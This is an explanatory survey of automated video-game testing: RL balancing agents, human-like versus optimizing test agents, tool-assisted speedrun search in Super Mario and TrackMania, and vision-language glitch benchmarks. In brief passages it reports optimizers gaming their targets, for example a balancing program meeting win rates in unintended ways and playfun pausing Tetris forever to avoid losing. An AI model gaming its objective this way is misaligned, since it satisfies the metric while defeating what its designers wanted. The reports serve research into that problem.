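Each experiment took about 96 hours, and in one 40-hour stretch the program found nothing better than what it already had. The researchers called the circle acceptable, but they called the equal version unsatisfactory because Saw beat Nail too often. With 50 games, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so even that judgement is not very secure.

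The equal version had faults that the win rates didn't show. Every robot could die from one or two hits, so matches were very short, and Saw's special ability was active almost all the time. The designer had asked only for certain win rates, and the program achieved them in ways the designer would not have wanted. Balancing programs are therefore open to the unhelpful kind of reward hacking, where the fault is in the tester's target.

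A designer preparing a patch may care more about how far a number can move before the game becomes unbalanced than about finding the perfect setting. In *Where Does Balance Break?*, Mukai, Kato and colleagues (2026) search for that limit. In their example, a character's attack power and speed can both vary, and the character counts as balanced if it wins between 40 and 60 per cent of its duels. The limit is a curve, since a fast character needs less attack power to become too strong. In places the curve runs along what they call a cliff, where a small change in either number sharply raises or lowers the win rate.

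The program tries settings in many directions, drops unpromising ones after a few games and uses the rest of its budget on settings close to the limit. The studio can keep the settings the program finds as tests and rerun them after each update. If one of them has moved out of the permitted range, somebody should check what the update changed.

### Balance tests for a live game

Most of these experiments used small games or old versions. The Finnish studio Supercell, however, has used RL agents to balance *mo.co*, a game launched worldwide in 2025 in which players fight monsters together and collect gear. According to *Balancing Player Experience without Players* (Ojala, 2025), a talk by a Supercell data scientist, the team runs balance tests for one to two weeks for each content update. The agents produce results within hours or days, the designers adjust the gear, enemies or levels, and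 the agents train again.

To keep up with this schedule, the team first trains a general agent on all maps with random gear and then specializes it for one scene, which takes 10 to 20 per cent of the time needed to train from scratch. During the second stage, a genetic algorithm looks for the best combination of gear. Players in *mo.co* fight monsters rather than each other, so there is no table of decks. Instead, the developers learned that particular items were too strong when the agents favoured them, as PocketGamer.biz reported in *How Mo.co used AI to test the player experience*.

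This is one of the few accounts of a studio running such tests as part of its regular work. It is weak evidence, because Ojala doesn't say how many exploits the agents found or compare them with what players did after an update.

### Agents and people

One objection to all of these methods is that a game balanced for very good agents may not be balanced for people. People might choose different options from the ones played in an equilibrium, and they might get different results with the same options.

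Researchers can test the first possibility on its own with data from human tournaments. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, Ramos and Soria (2026) built a win-rate table for the 14 most common deck types, using results from three weeks of *Pokémon* card tournaments in early 2026 with at least 50 players each. People played all the games, so any difference between the equilibrium and the decks players brought must come from the players' choices or from what the model leaves out.

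The decks people played differed greatly from the equilibrium. The most popular deck, Dragapult, made up 15.5 per cent of the field, but it won only 46.7 per cent of its games against the other common decks and was absent from the equilibrium. Raging Bolt made up 3.3 per cent of the field and won only 47.9 per cent of its games, yet it made up 29 per cent of the equilibrium, mainly because it beats Mega Absol, which beats the strongest deck, Grimmsnarl. A designer who relied on the equilibrium would worry about Grimmsnarl and Raging Bolt, even though players at those tournaments faced Dragapult most often.

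Some of this could be noise. When Ramos and Soria varied the win rates within their margins of error 10,000 times, Dragapult stayed out of the equilibrium in 78 per cent of cases, but the equilibrium contained exactly the same decks as the original in only 2 per cent. They point out that a tournament player may sensibly prefer a consistent deck to one with a higher average, and that people may stick with decks they know or can afford. The safest conclusion is that one can use an equilibrium to identify a weak deck fairly reliably, but not to predict well what people will play.

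The second possibility, that agents get different results from the same options, is harder to dismiss. *RuleSmith* (2026) balanced a game between two unequal sides by having language models play it. The sides then split 100 games 51 to 49, but giving one side a stronger model tipped the outcome towards that side. In the *Hearthstone* study, hunter decks evolved for an aggressive script won about 15 per cent of their games against the field, while those evolved for a defensive script won 50 per cent or more.

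Even a very strong agent's win rates can be misleading. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDefect*, trained agents for *Slay the Spire 2*, a single-player card game that went on sale unfinished in March 2026. At the highest difficulty, their agents won 77 per cent of runs with the character Defect, 74 per cent with Regent and 71 per cent with Silent. Human players of all levels won 15 to 20 per cent of the runs they uploaded with these characters. Setting the difficulty by the agents' results would make the game far too hard for most people. The gaps between characters are also difficult to interpret, and Chen and colleagues make no claim about balance. The amount of training ranged from 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions per character, so the agents may just have learned some characters better.

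The best evidence for the agents comes from Riot Games' card game *Legends of Runeterra*. Martinez (2022) reports in *Riot Games and deep reinforcement learning in gaming* that Riot trained an agent that won 48 per cent of its games against top human players, then compared ten decks by having the agent play against copies of itself. The agent correctly predicted the strongest deck, and the designers traced the problem to a single card. The results also moved in the same direction as data from real players, but Martinez doesn't say how closely they matched, and his account appeared on the website of a company that sells software for this kind of training. Still, one would expect an agent about as good as the best players to predict their results. To predict results for other players, a studio would need simulated players of differing skill and style. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a simple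 way to create them by varying how long the agents may plan.

The objection also depends on agents playing better than people, and they don't always. One item in *mo.co*, the Squid Blades, makes players invisible as long as they haven't attacked recently. Human players worked out that all four members of a team should sneak past the monsters and go straight for the boss. Ojala's agents earned a reward for each monster they killed, so they attacked on the way and lost their invisibility. With most of the smaller rewards removed, the agents sometimes learned to sneak but often failed to find the boss. If an agent wins too often with an item, designers can inspect its strategy and check whether a person could carry it out. But an agent that does badly with an item, as these did with the Squid Blades, may just not have learned how to use it.

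## Human-like testers compared with pure optimizers

Players of *mo.co* found a tactic with the Squid Blades that Supercell's agents missed. An agent trained only to maximize a reward, a pure optimizer, can also find faults that no player will ever encounter, such as a jump that works only if someone presses a button within one particular sixtieth of a second. Working on that jump takes a studio's time away from faults that spoil the game for everyone.

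Some faults take no skill to find. *Analysis of Incremental Design Changes in Video Games with Automatic Exploration* (Chang, 2022) describes an add-on for the game *RimWorld* that had about 30,000 active users. An update accidentally deleted a decimal point, changing 0.01 to 1, and characters in underwear became immune to bullets, fire and explosives. By the next morning, the add-on had nearly 50 new bug reports. An agent that played roughly as people do would have had a good chance of finding this fault before the update was released.

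An agent that imitates people may only repeat what players have already done. Researchers have compared human-like testers and pure optimizers directly in only a few small experiments.

### Learning what testers look for

In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019) made three puzzle games with four levels each, on grids from 6 by 7 to 10 by 11 squares. In the simplest game, the player picks up a key and walks through a door. In the others, the player also has to put out a fire or push two halves of a key together. The researchers planted 45 bugs by editing the rules, such as by deleting the line that stops a character at a certain wall.

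Fifteen people with varying experience of games and testing then looked for the bugs, playing each level as often as they liked. They produced 427 trajectories, each a recording of every action in a session. People testing a game play it very differently from people who want to win. An agent that just follows the intended route finishes the simplest game in at most 15 actions, but some testers took more than 100.

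To learn from these recordings, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. A tester may want several things in one session, so the program first cuts each recording wherever the tester starts interacting with something new, then joins neighbouring pieces if one set of rewards can explain them. Suppose a tester attacks some walls on the way to the door and afterwards attacks the key. One set of rewards can explain the walls and the door, but adding the key makes the recorded actions look less likely, so the program stores the key as a separate goal. Each goal includes the share of objects to test, such as a third of the walls, so that an agent can pursue it in another level.

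The agents also needed a memory of what they had tested. Bumping into a solid wall changes nothing in the game, so an agent rewarded for testing walls could bump into the same one forever. Ariyurek and colleagues gave each agent a grid that counted what it had tried and from which direction, and they limited how often it could earn the same reward.

The "synthetic" agent used no human data. The designer drew a graph of the steps a player is supposed to take, and a program listed every path through it. The program then copied each path many times and added to each copy one action that shouldn't advance the game, such as attacking the key. A baseline agent followed the intended paths without these additions. An automatic check compared every run with the graph and with rules such as "the character never overlaps a wall".

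The follow-up thesis, Arıyürek (2022), *Automated Video Game Testing Using Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives the exact results:

| Tester | Bugs found in game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 people together | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| One person (95% range for the average) | 43–56% | 30–46% | 27–44% |
| Human-like agents together | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic agent | 100% | 76% | 70% |
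| Baseline agent | 30% | 43% | 10% |

The thesis doesn't give the number of bugs per game, but these percentages fit totals of 10, 21 and 10. Those add up to 41 instead of 45, possibly because the researchers counted repeated occurrences of a bug once. If those totals are right, the people found 39 bugs, the human-like agents 36, the synthetic agent 33 and the baseline agent 13. The clearest lesson is that an agent that only plays the game as intended misses most of the bugs.

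The small lead of the human-like agents over the synthetic agent is harder to interpret. The human-like score combines agents modelled on 15 different testers, and the synthetic agent beat each of those agents. Their strength as a group came from the testers' variety. The human-like agents also had to work in levels they hadn't learned from, because the researchers took each agent's goals from the other three levels of the game.

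Arıyürek concludes that nobody can claim an agent will find more bugs by behaving more like the tester it was modelled on. The thesis also tested the same human-like goals in agents that use Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many partly random continuations of the game. These agents matched the testers' mix of interactions less closely than the agents in the table did. Even so, the two best versions found around 76 to 94 per cent of the bugs in game C, where the earlier agents had found 70 per cent. In game A, random moves led one of the tree search agents to a fake wall that its tester had never checked.

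The inference can also be wrong. When testers found a wall they could walk through, they tried to carry other objects through it. The program inferred an interest in walls generally, rather than in the fault that let testers walk through this one, so the agents tested ordinary walls.

### Play data, personas and slower hands

These agents imitate people who are trying to break a game. A studio that wants to know how customers will experience a level needs agents that play like customers. There are three common ways to get them.

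One way to build a human-like tester is to learn directly from play data. Gudmundsson, Eisen and colleagues (2018) did this at King for *Candy Crush Saga*, a puzzle game in which players swap neighbouring sweets to line up three of a kind. In *Human-Like Playtesting with Deep Learning*, they describe training a neural network on boards and the moves real players made, so that it learns to give those moves a high probability. In slides on the system, Asadi (2019) describes the input as more than 100 layers of yes-or-no values representing the board, and the output as probabilities for 144 moves, one for each neighbouring pair on a nine-by-nine board. Training doesn't reward the network for winning, so it should learn people's habitual mistakes along with their good moves.

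King uses the network to predict how difficult new levels will be. mobilegamer.biz's *How King balances human and AI-powered design in Candy Crush Saga* reports that the company's bots play thousands of times, and designers then decide whether the result is the experience they intended. A single network trained on all players imitates an average player who may not exist, so Anghileri (2018), in a thesis with King, trained separate agents on different groups of players. Training on human play requires a large supply of recordings, which a new game doesn't have.

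An optimizer can sometimes predict how difficult people will find a level if researchers calibrate it against human results. *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2021) used game-playing agents to predict how many people would pass a level and how many would stop playing. The agents' best attempts sometimes correlated more strongly with the human data than their average attempts. An agent that doesn't play like a person can therefore still help rank levels by difficulty, though it can't show a designer where people will get confused.

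Another way to make agents play more like humans is to give them personas, which are simplified player types with different goals. Holmgård and colleagues developed "procedural personas", each with its own reward, and Arıyürek tested four of this kind, all of which lose a point for dying. The Monster Killer earns points for killing monsters, the Treasure Collector for picking up treasure, the Completionist for both, and the Exit persona only for leaving the level.

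In a small dungeon, three of the four personas behaved the same way. The Monster Killer, the Treasure Collector and the Completionist each killed one monster, took one treasure and left by the nearest door, because training had settled on that easy route. With an added curiosity reward, the Monster Killer killed two monsters and took no treasure, while the Treasure Collector took three treasures and killed nothing. Arıyürek got clearer differences by giving the personas a sequence of goals, so that they looked for the exit only after meeting a target for monsters or treasure. The Completionist then killed five monsters and took eight treasures.

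Personas can show a designer which kinds of player a level puts at a disadvantage. In a level of the shooter *Doom*, the Treasure Collector died in 19 per cent of 1,000 runs, while the Monster Killer almost never died. Collecting treasure without killing the monsters was apparently the riskiest way to play. But Arıyürek chose the reward weights by hand, so the result applies to an imagined treasure hunter. De Woillemont and colleagues gave an agent its reward weights as an input, so a tester can shift gradually between styles without training a new agent for each. A studio can also describe a persona to a language model in words. With any of these methods, the studio still has to compare the agent with real players to find out whether anyone plays that way.

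The third way is to limit the agent's reactions and precision. Fuchs and colleagues let their *NHL 26* agent act only once every five frames, which allows 12 decisions a second at 60 frames a second. This limits how often the agent acts but doesn't delay its response to what it sees. Strictly imitating a person would also require that delay, and some random error in timing and aim.

Such error greatly affects exploits that depend on exact timing. If a person's button presses are equally likely to land anywhere within 50 milliseconds of the intended moment, they hit a one-frame window about one time in six. Three such presses in a row would succeed about once in 200 attempts. An agent with perfect timing succeeds every time, so its report would make the exploit look much easier than it is for a person.

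### Searching close to human play

A tester can combine imitation and optimization by starting with human play and letting the agent search around it. *Reveal-More* (Chang, Aytemiz and Smith, 2019) picks moments from a recording of a person's session and uses each as the starting point for a rapidly exploring random tree, the method that Zhan and colleagues had used on console games. The person gets past the locked doors and difficult jumps, and the program tries what the person didn't do at each stage.

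Chang counted the tiles, the small squares of the game world, that each method reached. In *Zelda*, the tree alone stopped making progress because it never found a dungeon door, while Reveal-More reached significantly more tiles than a human tester in the same time. In *Super Mario World*, the tree was ahead of the human player for several minutes and then slowed down, but Reveal-More was ahead of both from the start.

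With too few starting points from a 25-minute session, the search has too little to build on, and with too many, it mostly repeats what the person has already explored. Extra human play and extra computer time both brought diminishing gains.

Later experiments in Chang's dissertation suggest that imitators can do more than repeat what people did. Chang trained a neural network on human play in *Super Mario World* to choose the buttons the player would have pressed, given the contents of the game's memory. The network explored more of the game than the person had, in far less time. It may have reached new places because it could press buttons in a different order from the recording. Combining it with tree search made it worse at exploring. When Chang changed a level drastically, every method got stuck, although the imitator still explored the most. These results concern exploration and don't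 show how many bugs the extra territory contained.

Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, did count bugs. CCPT stands for Curiosity-Conditioned Proximal Trajectories. The researchers, most of them at EA, built a map comparable to the one Gordillo and colleagues had used and planted faults in it. They chose four places that were especially hard to reach and recorded six demonstrations of the intended way to each. The agents then trained with the reward

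R = α × curiosity + (1 − α) × imitation + goal reward

The imitation reward comes from a network that learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the demonstrator's, and it is higher when the agent's actions look more like the demonstrator's. The curiosity reward uses random network distillation to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent also gets 10 points for every step it spends in the goal area. For each episode, the program picks a random α between 0 and 1 and gives it to the agent as an input. The agent copies the demonstrations when α is near 0 and looks for a different way to the same goal when α is near 1.

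This design also helps people search the training record for bugs. The agent keeps returning to the demonstrated routes in low-α episodes, so those routes become familiar and earn little curiosity reward. After training, the program takes the episodes with α of at least 0.5 that reached the goal and flags any whose average curiosity reward is above a threshold. The flagged episodes took routes that differ a lot from the intended ones.

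| Agent | Distinct states visited | Bugs found | Bugs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CCPT, with α varying | 1.91 million | 13 | 13 |
| Equal mix, with α fixed at 0.5 | 1.14 million | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 million | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 million | 10 | 3 |

The purely curious agents visited 25 per cent more states than the CCPT agents but found only ten bugs, three fewer, and the program flagged just three of those ten. The imitators found almost nothing. CCPT's finds included a glitch that allowed endless jumping, which the agent had learned to use deliberately to get over a wall. They also included a prop that could be used to climb over a wall and a missing collision box in a small part of another wall.

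Sestini and colleagues don't report how many bugs they planted or how many flagged routes were harmless, so we can't tell from the table what share of the bugs CCPT missed. They acknowledge that it can miss bugs far from the demonstrations and that each area needs its own training run. They also didn't ask people to try the exploits, one of which required precise double jumps. Starting near human play makes it more plausible that players will find an exploit, but they may still be unable to perform it.

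### Choosing by purpose

A studio should use an agent that plays like its customers, mistakes included, to answer questions about difficulty and experience. Play data is the best basis for such an agent when there is enough of it. For a new game, the studio has to rely on personas or on an optimizer calibrated with a few human playtests, and designers should treat the predictions as provisional until customers play the game.

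The average player is the wrong model for finding the exploits that players will discover. If one in 100,000 of a game's million players discovers a trick, ten people know it, and one of them can teach the rest with a video. A method such as CCPT, with limits on reaction time and precision, is better suited to finding these exploits than pure imitation. A skilled person should try an exploit by hand before the studio prioritizes a fix.

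Testing an online economy requires fewer limits on the agent. One player who learns to duplicate a valuable item can sell copies to everyone else, and that player may use a program to send inputs faster and more precisely than a person could. An agent held to human speed and precision would miss the exploits such a player would look for, so it makes more sense to let an optimizer act as fast as the game's servers allow and to reward it for the money or items it gains.

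Finding crashes doesn't require human-like play either, since a crash is a failure however the program reached it. Random inputs and varied optimizers are suitable, and the fake wall in Arıyürek's game shows how randomness can expose a fault that a careful tester overlooked. If the agents find more crashes than the team can fix at once, developers can replay each one with human delays and timing errors and first fix those that still occur.

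## Tool-assisted speedruns and brute-force input search

The makers of a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) build a playthrough input by input instead of playing in real time. They usually work in an emulator, a program that imitates a games console, and have it replay the whole list of inputs. They don't need fast reactions or steady hands, so they can routinely use a jump that works only within one particular sixtieth of a second, though such a jump may not matter to a studio's customers. They are limited by how well they understand the game and how many inputs they can try, and some use a program to try some of those inputs for them.

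### Building a run one frame at a time

The method depends on determinism, meaning that the emulator always produces the same game from the same starting state and inputs. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, explains why recordings for the NES, Nintendo's 8-bit console, can be small. The controller has eight buttons, and a game can read them only once per frame, 60 times a second. One frame of input therefore fits in one byte, and five minutes of play fit in 18,000 bytes.

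Frame advance lets the player move a paused game forward one frame at a time and choose the buttons for each frame. When an attempt fails, the player loads a savestate, a full copy of the game's memory, and records new inputs over the old ones, which players call re-recording. frKieran, mkdasher and colleagues (2025), in *Submission #9603*, list 123,469 re-records for a run of *Super Mario 64* that grabs every tree in the game. The run lasts eight minutes and 25 seconds, or 30,311 frames, so they made about four re-records per frame. frKieran started work on it at the end of October 2024, five months before the team submitted it.

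Players also watch the game's memory, because the screen shows the game's state only roughly. The NES has 2,048 bytes of general memory, and its games usually keep each important value at a fixed address. In *Super Mario Bros.*, one byte holds the number of lives, another the world and a third the level. A player who can read Mario's exact position and speed can see that a different input has gained a fraction of a pixel, long before the gain adds up to a whole frame.

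Random events also depend on the inputs. According to the notes for a new *Super Mario 64* run on TASVideos (2026), a website that archives these runs, the game's random numbers follow a fixed cycle of 65,114 values. When Mario walks slowly with the stick pushed far enough, he kicks up a dust particle, and each particle advances the cycle by four values. Players add dust until the coins and enemies behave the way the players want.

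A real console is less predictable than an emulator. When one player replayed that run five times on a Nintendo 64, the total time ranged from 1:14:04.45 to 1:14:04.57.

### What a submission has to prove

A submission to TASVideos is a file of inputs that other people can replay. TASVideos also asks for the emulator and its version, any changed settings, and a checksum of the game file, a short code for confirming that two copies are identical. A judge then replays the inputs. If they don't stay synchronized with the game on an official release of an accepted emulator, the site can't accept the run.

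The TASVideos rules also normally require a run to start from power-on, play from the beginning and finish the game. Starting from a savestate is allowed only in special circumstances, and ordinary runs can't use devices that alter the game's memory. A run that aims for speed must match or beat every known record, and the judges shouldn't be able to shorten it easily.

The site's most important rule for testing is that it bans techniques that work only because of an emulation bug. If the site has already published a run that uses a known emulator bug, a slower run that avoids the bug replaces it. Runs found by search programs need this check at least as much as runs made by people, because a program may find a fault in the emulator and none in the game. For the same reason, a studio that tests in a simplified simulator should replay each exploit it finds in the real game.

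### Why trying everything fails

Since a run is only a list of button presses, it seems natural to have a computer try every possible list. Eight buttons give 2⁸ = 256 combinations on each frame, so n frames give 256ⁿ sequences. Murphy's emulator needed about 500 microseconds to simulate a frame. That is 2,000 frames a second, or 33 times the speed of the console, and it still gets nowhere:

| Length of the sequence | Possible sequences | Time to try them all |
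|---|---:|---:|
| 1 frame | 256 | 0.13 seconds |
| 2 frames | 65,536 | 33 seconds |
| 3 frames | 16.8 million | 2.3 hours |
| 4 frames | 4.3 billion | 25 days |
| 5 frames | 1.1 trillion | 17 years |
| 10 frames | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 19 trillion years |

The times are for a program that makes a savestate after every frame, so it never replays the opening frames that two sequences share. Ten frames are a sixth of a second of play. A computer a million times faster could search only about two and a half frames further in the same time.

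Analogue controls make the search space even larger. In the racing game *TrackMania*, steering has 131,073 possible positions, according to SaiMoen's *Explaining Input Simplification*. Ten steps of steering alone give about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ possible sequences.

### Making the search smaller

A TASVideos forum post, *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals*, notes that even a single button over 30 frames allows about a billion input sequences, but that nearly all of them press and release the button repeatedly to little effect. A player who wants Mario to run right just holds the button down.

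Suppose the program may press the button only once during the 30 frames, but can choose when to press it and how long to hold it. There are 465 ways to press it and one way to leave it alone, and Murphy's emulator could test all 466 in about seven seconds. If none of them works, the player knows for certain that no single press from that starting state will trigger the glitch, which a random search could never establish. But the program also misses any glitch that requires two presses, so someone with a good idea of what the glitch requires has to choose the restriction.

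The program also needs a target it can read from memory as a number, such as Mario's horizontal position on the last frame. The number has to reflect what the player wants. An input sequence that gives Mario the highest speed after 30 frames is no use if he hits a wall on the next frame.

Merging equivalent states also saves computation. The jump button has no effect for most of the time Mario is in the air, so many different input sequences leave the game in the same state. Murphy's program stores up to 100,000 simulated steps. When the same state and input recur, it looks up the result instead of running the emulator. Storing steps makes each new one about 13 per cent slower, so it saves time overall only if more than roughly 13 per cent of steps are repeats. If six of the eight buttons had no effect during a jump, the 256¹⁰ possible input sequences over ten frames would lead to at most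 4¹⁰ states, or about a million.

The program can safely treat two states as one only if they match in every byte. Clocks and counters make full memory a bad basis for a curiosity reward, but they cause less trouble here because two input sequences of the same length usually leave a clock at the same value. The program can merge far more states if it ignores small differences, as Go-Explore does with nearby positions, but it may then discard a hidden difference that a glitch depends on.

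When there are still too many possibilities to list, the program has to sample them. The forum thread *Lua Brute Force Bot* describes the simplest version, in which each button has about a 50 per cent chance of being down on each frame. It recommends this method for manipulating luck and for improving a few frames at a time. Random input suits luck manipulation because many different inputs may produce the same lucky result. A precise trick may have only one solution, which random input is unlikely to find.

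### Small changes to a good lap

*TrackMania* players usually start from a run that already works. Their main tool is TMInterface, which the forum post *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable* introduced to TAS makers. The game suits tool-assisted play because its replay files contain only inputs and are fully deterministic. TMInterface can save and reload states and run the game dozens of times faster than normal.

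These players use "brute force" to mean a random search rather than an exhaustive one. The program randomly changes a few inputs in the base run and simulates the result. If the new version scores better, it becomes the base for the next change. Otherwise the program discards it and tries again.

The player decides how much the program can change the base run. The guide *bf intuition* compares the process to walking, in which one setting loosely controls the step size. Larger steps can help with a difficult trick when the base run doesn't yet look much like the desired result. Another setting limits the changes to a window of time. Newcomers often give the program an entire hand-driven lap, ask for a better finish time, and are confused by the result.

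A whole lap is a bad window for the search because a small steering change at the start alters the car's position and angle at every later corner, while the recorded steering for those corners stays the same. Most early changes therefore end in a crash, even if they would have helped a driver who could adjust. Changing one second of driving and measuring the result just afterwards avoids most of this problem.

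Brute-force search can also optimize measurements other than time. Sai-Moen's *Speed Ladder* looks for the highest speed within a short window and moves the window after a set number of attempts. A car that gains speed this way can still be badly placed for the next corner, so players sometimes need to set conditions as well as a target. Sai-Moen's *Finetuner* lets them require the car to stay within a certain area while the program works towards a particular position, rotation or speed. Other scripts search for the position that triggers a "nosebug", a glitch people have already found, at one spot on one track.

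### A program that learns its own target

Murphy also tried to automate the choice of target. His program learnfun takes a recording of a person playing, which for *Super Mario Bros.* lasted about 4,000 frames, and looks for values in memory that tend to rise. One value is often not enough to track progress. When Mario goes from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level number falls from 4 to 1 even though he has advanced. learnfun therefore uses the "lexicographic ordering" of the paper's title, which compares several values in order, much as a dictionary orders words by their letters. It compares the world first, and compares the level only when two moments are in the same world.

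The program creates many such orderings from different parts of the recording, and most of them are imperfect. It gives each one a weight:

weight = V(last frame) − V(first frame)

V is the rank, from 0 to 1, of the current value among all the values the ordering took during the recording. An ordering that rises steadily gets a weight near 1, and one that falls gets 0.

A second program, playfun, uses these weights to play the game. In an early attempt, Murphy had the computer try all 256 button combinations on each frame and keep the best. At best, Mario twitched in place, because the input on one frame rarely affects progress on the next. The finished program works with ten-frame sequences of input, mostly copied from the human recording, and looks further ahead.

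The program keeps 40 continuations of the game, each between 50 and 800 frames long. It takes the first ten frames of each as a candidate for the next move and tests every candidate by running all 40 continuations after it. Then it commits to the candidate with the best prospects, drops the worst continuations, and replaces some of them with altered copies of the best. If a continuation lasts 400 frames on average, each choice takes 40 × 40 × 400 = 640,000 simulated frames, minus any the program can look up. Each choice adds ten frames to the finished run, so that is 64,000 simulated frames per finished frame. A fast desktop computer of the time needed about an hour to produce 16 seconds of play.

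With this much computing, Mario finished the first level every time and the second level in each of about three attempts, but he kept dying in the third level. The program also exploited a bug. Mario bounced off one enemy and rose into the feet of another, which should have hurt him. But the game counts contact as a stomp whenever Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him, and he had just started to fall. He bounced again and landed on a platform he couldn't otherwise have reached. As with EA's missing wall, a person had to watch the result to recognise the fault.

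In other games, the learned target was a poor guide. In *Tetris*, placing a piece immediately earns a few points, so playfun piled the pieces up carelessly. Just before it would have lost, it paused the game and never resumed. In *The Karate Kid*, the aim is to reduce the opponent's health, but learnfun can only learn from values that go up.

Murphy lost the most time to a mistake in his own scoring. In the second level, Mario would jump onto a ledge to collect coins and stay stuck there until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of processor time on the problem, mainly improving the search. While writing the paper, he noticed that the code treated every ordering's value on the first frame as 0. An ordering that fell from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore got a weight of 0.5 when it should have got none. After he corrected this, Mario collected the coins and jumped back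 down almost immediately.

### People and programs in Super Mario 64

playfun came across its bug without any hint from a person. The best-known glitches in *Super Mario 64* have a different history: people discovered them, worked out the rules behind them and planned a route. Programs then helped with the exact inputs for some of the parts.

The Moat Door Skip lets Mario get into the castle's basement without the key that normally opens it, and it relies on several oddities in the game. A long jump multiplies Mario's speed by 1.5, and the game limits his forward speed to 48 but not his backward speed. If he started at 20 and didn't slow down in the air, 27 backward long jumps would take his speed past a million. At that speed he can travel far outside the map. When the game checks for floors and ceilings, it wraps his position round to a smaller number, so it still detects the floor of the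 ordinary map beneath him. Players call these distant places parallel universes.

Parallel universes have no water. To do the skip, Mario builds up speed in an area below the moat, leaves with that speed stored, and swims out of the moat. He then uses the stored speed to reach a parallel universe and approaches the underwater door from there. The trick works because the game checks for contact with the door before it checks for water.

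A program that rewarded Mario for getting closer to the door would have been unlikely to try these steps, since most of them take him away from it. Players had wanted such a skip for a long time. According to the makers' account on TASVideos, one of them, Tyler Kehne, worked out how to carry the speed to a suitable place to jump from. The resulting run needs only one key and was 2,457 frames (about 41 seconds) faster than its predecessor. Other new strategies and optimizations also contributed to the improvement, according to TASVideos.

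Such a plan contains smaller problems that suit a computer, such as building up enough speed in one corner in as few frames as possible. A program called Scattershot does this kind of work for *Super Mario 64*. In a forum thread with posts by Alyosha, Tompa and others, one player reports that it "absolutely rolled" human TAS makers in the level Whomp's Fortress. The tree run reuses a Scattershot version of the backward long jumps in the area below the moat, which frKieran credits to another player, Krithalith. The division of labour here is fairly clear, as people knew that they needed speed in that area and which move produces it, and the program searched for the inputs.

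The amount of time Scattershot saves is much less clear. The report about Whomp's Fortress doesn't give the number of frames saved or the computing time. Another post in the thread reports a 47-frame saving in the one-key run but doesn't say whether a program found it.

Players can also choose a target other than time. In the A Button Challenge, they try to collect the game's stars with as few presses of the jump button as possible. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Tool-Assisted Speedrunning Reveals The Inner-Life Of Video Games* describes a player named Scott who pursues it with a team of 12 others. By April 2024, the minimum for all 120 stars was 13 presses on the original Japanese cartridge, according to Ukikipedia's *A Button Challenge*. For 70 stars, the minimum was one press on that cartridge but none on the Japanese version for Nintendo's Wii. A search on one version can therefore miss what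 is possible on another.

Fans have also decompiled *Super Mario 64*, reconstructing readable source code from the program on the cartridge. People can read this code to learn the order in which the game makes its checks, and a program can run it directly on a PC without emulating the whole console. The makers of the 2026 TASVideos run that collects all 120 stars thank the developers of libsm64, a tool based on the decompiled code, and of STROOP, which displays the game's memory. They don't say how much of the improvement came from automated search.

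That run is more than seven minutes faster than the previous one, from 2012, but the gains were uneven. The star "The Big House in the Sky" went from 39.43 seconds to 20.90, because the players used a glitch to build up speed on a slow flying carpet and left it behind. "Secret of the Haunted Books" went from 10.60 to 10.57, a gain of one frame at 30 frames a second. "Express Elevator" was still 7.10 after 14 years. That may be the fastest possible time, or there may be a faster way that nobody has thought of and nothing has led a program to try.

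## Language and vision models as game testers

The search programs that help with tool-assisted runs work towards a number in the game's memory and can't distinguish bugs from intended behavior. With a language model, a tester can instead ask in words for it to finish a quest and report anything odd, and get back a description that a developer can read. A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images. These models have learned from huge collections of text and pictures that chairs don't float and that walls stop people, so a studio doesn't have to teach them this for each game.

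Some researchers only show models recordings of play, which tests whether they can recognise a fault that somebody else has reached and triggered. Others let a model control a character, so it has to reach, trigger and recognise the fault itself.

### Looking at screenshots and clips

*GlitchBench* (Taesiri, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could describe what was wrong in a single game screenshot. It contains 923 images, each with a short description of the glitch. It is now mostly of historical interest, partly because a still image can't show movement glitches, such as an object that shakes or suddenly flies off.

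Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameQA-Bench*, widened the test to nine tasks, with samples from more than 800 games and nine artificial scenes. They compared 16 models:

| Task | Samples | Best score | Best model |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Say whether an object is poking through a character | 686 | 87.8% | GPT-4.1 |
| Say whether an image contains a glitch | 1,000 | 82.8% | GPT-4o |
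| Say whether a video contains a glitch | 1,000 | 78.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Write a bug report from an image | 100 | 54.0% | GPT-4o |
| Check details of a scene | 100 | 53.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Write a bug report from a video | 100 | 52.0% | GPT-4o |
| Compare two versions of a scene, ignoring permitted changes | 250 | 45.2% | o4-mini |
| Check menus, charts and other on-screen information | 100 | 40.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
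| Detect a glitch in a 50-second clip and find its first frame | 100 | 36.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

GPT-4.1 had the best overall average, 51.0 per cent. Scores are much higher for the tasks at the top of the table, but these need only a yes or no answer, so random guessing would get half of them right. The models had particular trouble with unnatural body positions, small overlaps between objects and violations of common sense, such as a character aiming a gun that isn't there. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

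Video was harder for some models because they received only sampled frames. Only the Gemini models accept video directly, so the researchers gave the other commercial models one frame per second. A glitch that lasts a third of a second has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in one of those frames. GPT-4o, the best model on images, scored 57 per cent on videos and found the first faulty frame in one clip out of 100.

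A studio also has far more ordinary footage than footage of bugs. Suppose one frame in 100 contains a bug, and a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of the frames with bugs and 80 per cent of those without. Out of 10,000 frames, the model correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 1,980, so a person checking the flagged frames finds a bug in about one of every 26.

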